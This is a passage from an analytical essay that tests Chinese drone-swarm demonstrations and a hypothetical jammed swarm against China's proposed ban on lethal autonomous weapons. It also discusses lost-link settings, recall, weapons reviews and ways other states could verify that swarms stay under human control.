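A case falls outside the ban if even one criterion is "not met". Atlas falls outside it because the attack was not indiscriminate. The drone hit the command vehicle and left the two similar targets alone. One success is weak evidence of accuracy, but a swarm that sometimes picks the wrong target is still not indiscriminate in China's sense.

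The programs in the two studies fall outside the proposed ban because they are not weapons. China wants the talks to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", and a program in a simulator has no payload. If a manufacturer loaded HG-STR into armed drones, the system would meet the lethality criterion. It might no longer meet the autonomy criterion, because the manufacturer could add an approval step.

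HG-STR's memory and message filter do not give a drone new abilities during a mission unless training continues after delivery, though both features sound like evolution. Zhang and colleagues call the filter "learnable," which means that training sets it, instead of an engineer writing its rules by hand.

The January test has no "not met" entry in the table, so the table cannot formally exclude it from the ban. The test is still very unlikely to fall under the ban, because an army would hardly build a swarm that attacks regardless of the target when its own soldiers might be nearby.

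China also asked the GGE to distinguish defensive autonomous weapons from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. Beihang's hawk-like drones defend a base against other drones, so they would presumably be among the less worrying cases. But China did not explain whether either distinction would affect which weapons states prohibit.

### A swarm that carries on without its operator

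Suppose an operator orders 40 armed drones to destroy any missile launcher in a 20-by-20-kilometre area. The drones have an hour of battery life and software that does not change. For the first ten minutes, the operator watches them and steers one away from a village. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drones keep searching. Twenty-five minutes later, one of them finds what its software classifies as a launcher and destroys it.

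This swarm is lethal, but it attacks only one class of vehicle and does not evolve. It therefore falls outside China's proposed ban, even if it counts as autonomous and impossible to terminate.

Those two characteristics would matter much more under a broader ban. In a statement on the rolling text before the 2026 Review Conference, Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". That ban could cover a weapon that is not indiscriminate and does not evolve. A government could still argue that the imaginary swarm does not "inherently" lack human control, because it lacks it only when someone jams it.

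### Human control during "the entire process"

China defines a weapon as autonomous only if it operates without human control "during the entire process of executing a task", so whether the imaginary swarm would fall under the proposed ban depends on when the task begins.

China is very unlikely to have meant that a task begins with the operator's order. On that reading, human control was never completely absent from the demonstrations, but no weapon would ever count as autonomous, because someone orders every mission.

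If the task lasts from launch until the last drone lands or crashes, steering one drone away from the village counts as intervening, so the swarm would not be autonomous even though nobody took part in the strike. This is probably the most natural reading, but it has the odd result that an army could keep any swarm out of the ban by having the operator give it one trivial instruction after take-off.

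If each attack is a separate task, the process runs from finding the launcher to destroying it, and the swarm was autonomous because no person was involved. This reading best serves the rule's purpose, since a ban on lethal weapons is about the attack more than the flight. It would also prevent an early human correction from exempting everything the swarm does afterward.

The case would be harder if the operator had only watched during the first ten minutes. China's description of acceptable weapons explains "human control" partly as being able to suspend the weapon, which suggests that the ability to step in is a form of control. On the launch-to-landing reading, ten minutes with a working link might therefore be enough to keep the swarm outside the ban.

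### A recall order that the drones cannot receive

The imaginary drones have a recall function, but they cannot receive the order for the last 50 minutes of their flight. If an operator learned from another source during that time that a bus had parked beside the launcher, they could not recall the drones. China's definition requires that there be "no way to terminate the operation" once it has started. The swarm meets this condition if the definition applies to the situation after the link fails, but not if it applies to the design, which includes a way to stop.

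Judging a weapon by its design is reasonable when a lost link is a rare fault. A cruise missile with an abort function still counts as stoppable even though its receiver might break. This approach is much less reasonable for a swarm bought to operate under jamming. Zhang and colleagues designed HG-STR for a network that keeps breaking into pieces. If a weapon using it had an equally fragile link to its operator, it would routinely lose that link during missions, and a recall order would often be useless when it was needed.

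Better radios would help somewhat. Hosford found that China's civilian drone industry makes a data link with a range of 100 kilometres, and considers that range unusual for civilian use. A longer range lets an operator recall drones from further away, but it does not by itself protect the link against jamming.

Recall can also work for only part of a swarm. If 30 drones receive the order, directly or through their neighbours, and ten do not, the operator has ended most of the operation, but it continues for people near those ten. China's definitions refer to "the device" in the singular and do not cover this case.

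An empty battery also ends the operation, after an hour at most. The wording of the proposed ban might allow this to count as termination, because it does not require a person to do it. But every drone eventually runs out of power, so under that reading no drone would be impossible to terminate. The battery also runs out at a time unrelated to what the swarm is attacking.

A timer is a better safeguard. If the operator sets a 15-minute limit before launch, the swarm has a quarter of the time to do harm, and a person has chosen that limit. But if something goes wrong after five minutes, the operator still cannot stop the swarm.

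### Changing the lost-link setting

The table keeps the same drones, order and jamming, and changes only what the drones do once the link fails.

| Lost-link setting | Who chooses the target after the link fails | Can a person stop the attack? | Under the proposed ban? | Suspendable "at any time"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Nobody | There is no attack to stop | No | Yes, in effect |
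| Continue to a vehicle the operator has already marked | The operator chose it earlier | No | No | No |
| Continue searching for launchers | Software, within a class the operator named | No | No | No |
| Choose new kinds of target, such as fuel lorries | Software | No | No, unless the drones also attack indiscriminately and evolve | No |

The setting greatly affects human control but has almost no effect on whether the ban applies. Even drones that start hunting fuel lorries would fall outside the ban if they attacked only military lorries. If the drones had learned to do this on their own, they might have four of the five characteristics but would still fall outside it.

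The safety of even the safest setting, returning to base, depends on how long the software waits before it treats the radio link as lost, which a brochure would probably leave out. The software has to wait because links often drop for a moment. If it waits 30 seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres and might complete an attack. The developers could prevent this by forbidding new attacks from the first second without contact.

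### Suspension "at any time"

No weapon can literally meet China's condition that people be able to suspend it "at any time". A drone 50 metres from its target and flying at 100 kilometres an hour will hit it in less than two seconds, before an operator could react. A fair reading of the condition has to exempt those last seconds, but it can't exempt 50 minutes.

The swarm that keeps searching for launchers therefore lacks at least two characteristics of the prohibited class but also fails the condition for the acceptable class. The same is true of a swarm that continues to a marked vehicle. This need not rule out the missiles that armies have long used and that nobody can recall, because the condition applies only to autonomous weapons, and most definitions of those would exclude a missile that flies to a target its crew picked.

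China could object that in this example the enemy's jamming, not the weapon's design, removes human control. It asks governments to consider "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they regulate acceptable weapons, and that confrontation includes jamming. A government could cite this to excuse lost links, but because designers know to expect jamming, it is at least as good a reason to make drones return or hold fire when they lose contact.

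The 2022 condition would be demanding if Chinese manufacturers applied it. The voluntary standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control requires a drone that is cut off to continue its preset task. An armed swarm that followed this clause during an attack would fail the condition. An exception for tasks that involve force would be one way to reconcile the two, but the standard has none.

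The Atlas engineer spoke of drones that work with no signal and no human operator, but CCTV's Chinese text presents these abilities as goals. The remarks therefore do not show that today's system fails the condition, though they do show that its developers are aiming for a swarm for which the condition would be very hard to meet.

According to Rediff, the developers claimed only that the drones in the January test could plan routes and search under interference. The swarm would fail the condition only if it could also attack when nobody could stop it.

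The armed robot dogs from the same television series as Atlas come closest to meeting the condition, because they reportedly need human confirmation before a strike, as eWeek also noted. If the software enforces this, a dog that loses contact cannot begin a new attack. CCTV's broadcast included this approval rule for the dogs, but CCTV+ mentions no such rule for the swarm. The omission is weak evidence that Atlas lacks one, because the CCTV+ script for foreign broadcasters is short and focuses on what the drones can do.

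### Developing and displaying a swarm

None of the four cases would breach a ban limited to use, which is what China proposed in 2018 and probably still wants. Under such a ban, the engineers could have carried out the same tests, displays and simulations with a weapon that had all five characteristics.

There is also no ban in place, because the Review Conference of November 2026 ended without one. Asking whether a swarm falls under China's proposal tests China's consistency but has no legal consequences.

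China's request for "self-restraint" in research is a more awkward standard, because it applies before anyone uses a weapon. A natural science fund and an open research programme of a national key laboratory for airborne sensing funded the HG-STR study. The Chinese state was therefore supporting research on drones that select and strike targets while its diplomats were asking for restraint. The two may be consistent, since restraint can mean careful research instead of none. But China has never explained what research it would give up, so almost any project could meet the standard.

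### Is China's record consistent?

Read literally, China's proposals are consistent with its demonstrations. It proposed to ban weapons with five characteristics, and no swarm it has shown is known to have all five. It also called for a ban on use, and the known cases are tests, displays and studies. Critics who present Atlas as a weapon China wants to ban are wrong about the proposal.

A more critical view is that the record is consistent only because the definition is so narrow. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues much of this. The argument is stronger if indiscriminate killing and evolution are removed from the definition, leaving a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop. Atlas would then no longer be clearly outside the ban, because its entries for autonomy and termination are both "unknown". The imaginary swarm would fall under the ban if each attack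 counted as a separate task and a jammed recall order did not count as a way to stop it.

Even with a wider definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a ban on use would leave China free to develop the swarms and show them on television. Either the narrow definition or the limit to use is enough to exempt the demonstrations, so a critic would have to object to both.

Mako also argues that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. In the hypothetical strike, a commander chose to send the swarm into a jammed area, an operator specified the class of target, and developers trained the software to recognise it. If the "launcher" was really a crane, each of them could blame the others, and China's papers do not make clear who would be responsible for the mistake.

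Atlas, at least, falls outside the proposed ban whatever its approval and lost-link settings are. But nobody can judge whether the swarms meet the broader principle that weapons must stay under human control without knowing those settings. A swarm that waits for approval and returns when it loses contact would satisfy that principle. Two software changes could make the same aircraft violate it, and the television footage might look identical.

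China has therefore kept within the ban it proposed, but it has not shown that its swarms meet its own conditions for an acceptable weapon. This uncertainty counts more against China than for it, because its government could disclose the settings and has chosen not to.

### What a national weapons review can establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires China to review new weapons. This duty applies long before a weapon reaches combat, so it covers a stage that a ban on use does not.

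The reviewers assess the weapon against the law that binds their state. China's five characteristics are only a proposal, and so is the condition that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Chinese reviewers could therefore find a swarm lawful without checking it against either. They would have to check whether soldiers can direct the swarm at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires.

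A serious review would still need to examine the control settings, because a swarm that may be lawful when it searches an empty desert for ten minutes may not be when it searches a town for an hour. Reviewers should also repeat the review when developers change the software, since replacing "return" with "continue searching" can alter the risk to civilians more than a new warhead would.

Mako notes that China, like other major powers, is secretive about these reviews. The public doesn't know whether Chinese reviewers examined Atlas, which settings they tested, or whether they have ever rejected a drone. Other governments therefore have to take China's word for the result, although the secrecy doesn't show that the reviews are missing or careless.

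Outside checks are limited. Mako lists the International Committee of the Red Cross, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court, but their investigators mostly arrive after an attack, and China is not a member of the court.

### Why outsiders cannot see the settings

An observer can count a swarm's drones and sometimes identify their payloads, but can't see the rule for approving a strike, because it is in the software. The hardware for recognising targets can also be small. Hosford describes a Chinese company's module for "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a 10-inch quadrotor, a drone small enough to carry in one hand. From the ground, a drone with this module might look the same as one whose pilot does all the aiming.

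An observer also cannot tell from radio signals alone whether a person approved an attack or chose its target. An encrypted transmission just before an attack could be an operator's approval or a routine battery report. A drone that attacks without receiving anything may have picked its own target, or it may be flying to a vehicle that an officer marked half an hour earlier.

Procurement records can help researchers somewhat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used 2,857 Chinese contract award notices for military AI from 2023 and 2024. A notice for drones that hold fire after losing contact would be useful evidence, especially if several buyers used the same wording. But a contract shows only what the buyer ordered, and soldiers may be able to change the setting after delivery.

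### What could show compliance

The easiest step would be for China to publish a rule for what armed swarms do when they lose contact with their operators. The rule could, for example, forbid drones to begin an attack while out of contact unless an operator has already approved the specific target. Publishing it would reveal no radio frequencies or source code. It would not prove that units follow the rule, but other governments could compare later demonstrations with it.

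Logs would provide stronger evidence. They could record the operator's orders, the time the link failed and the software's basis for each attack. Human Rights Watch objected when the drafters removed a requirement that the effects of autonomous weapons be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Logs would help meet both conditions, but a drone that crashes into its target may destroy its own, so the drones would have to send copies to one another or to the launcher.

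A government could also give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. After a disputed attack, investigators could check whether a recovered drone ran the approved version. They would need a drone with its memory intact, and a match would not show that the software was safe.

For a direct test, China could invite foreign observers to a range and let them choose when to send the recall order and when to cut the link. The observers would count how many drones stopped, how long each took and whether any began an attack in the meantime. They would need many trials, because even if all 100 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or six drones in a swarm of 200. The PLA could also load different software the next day, so the test would show only that a controllable version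 exists.
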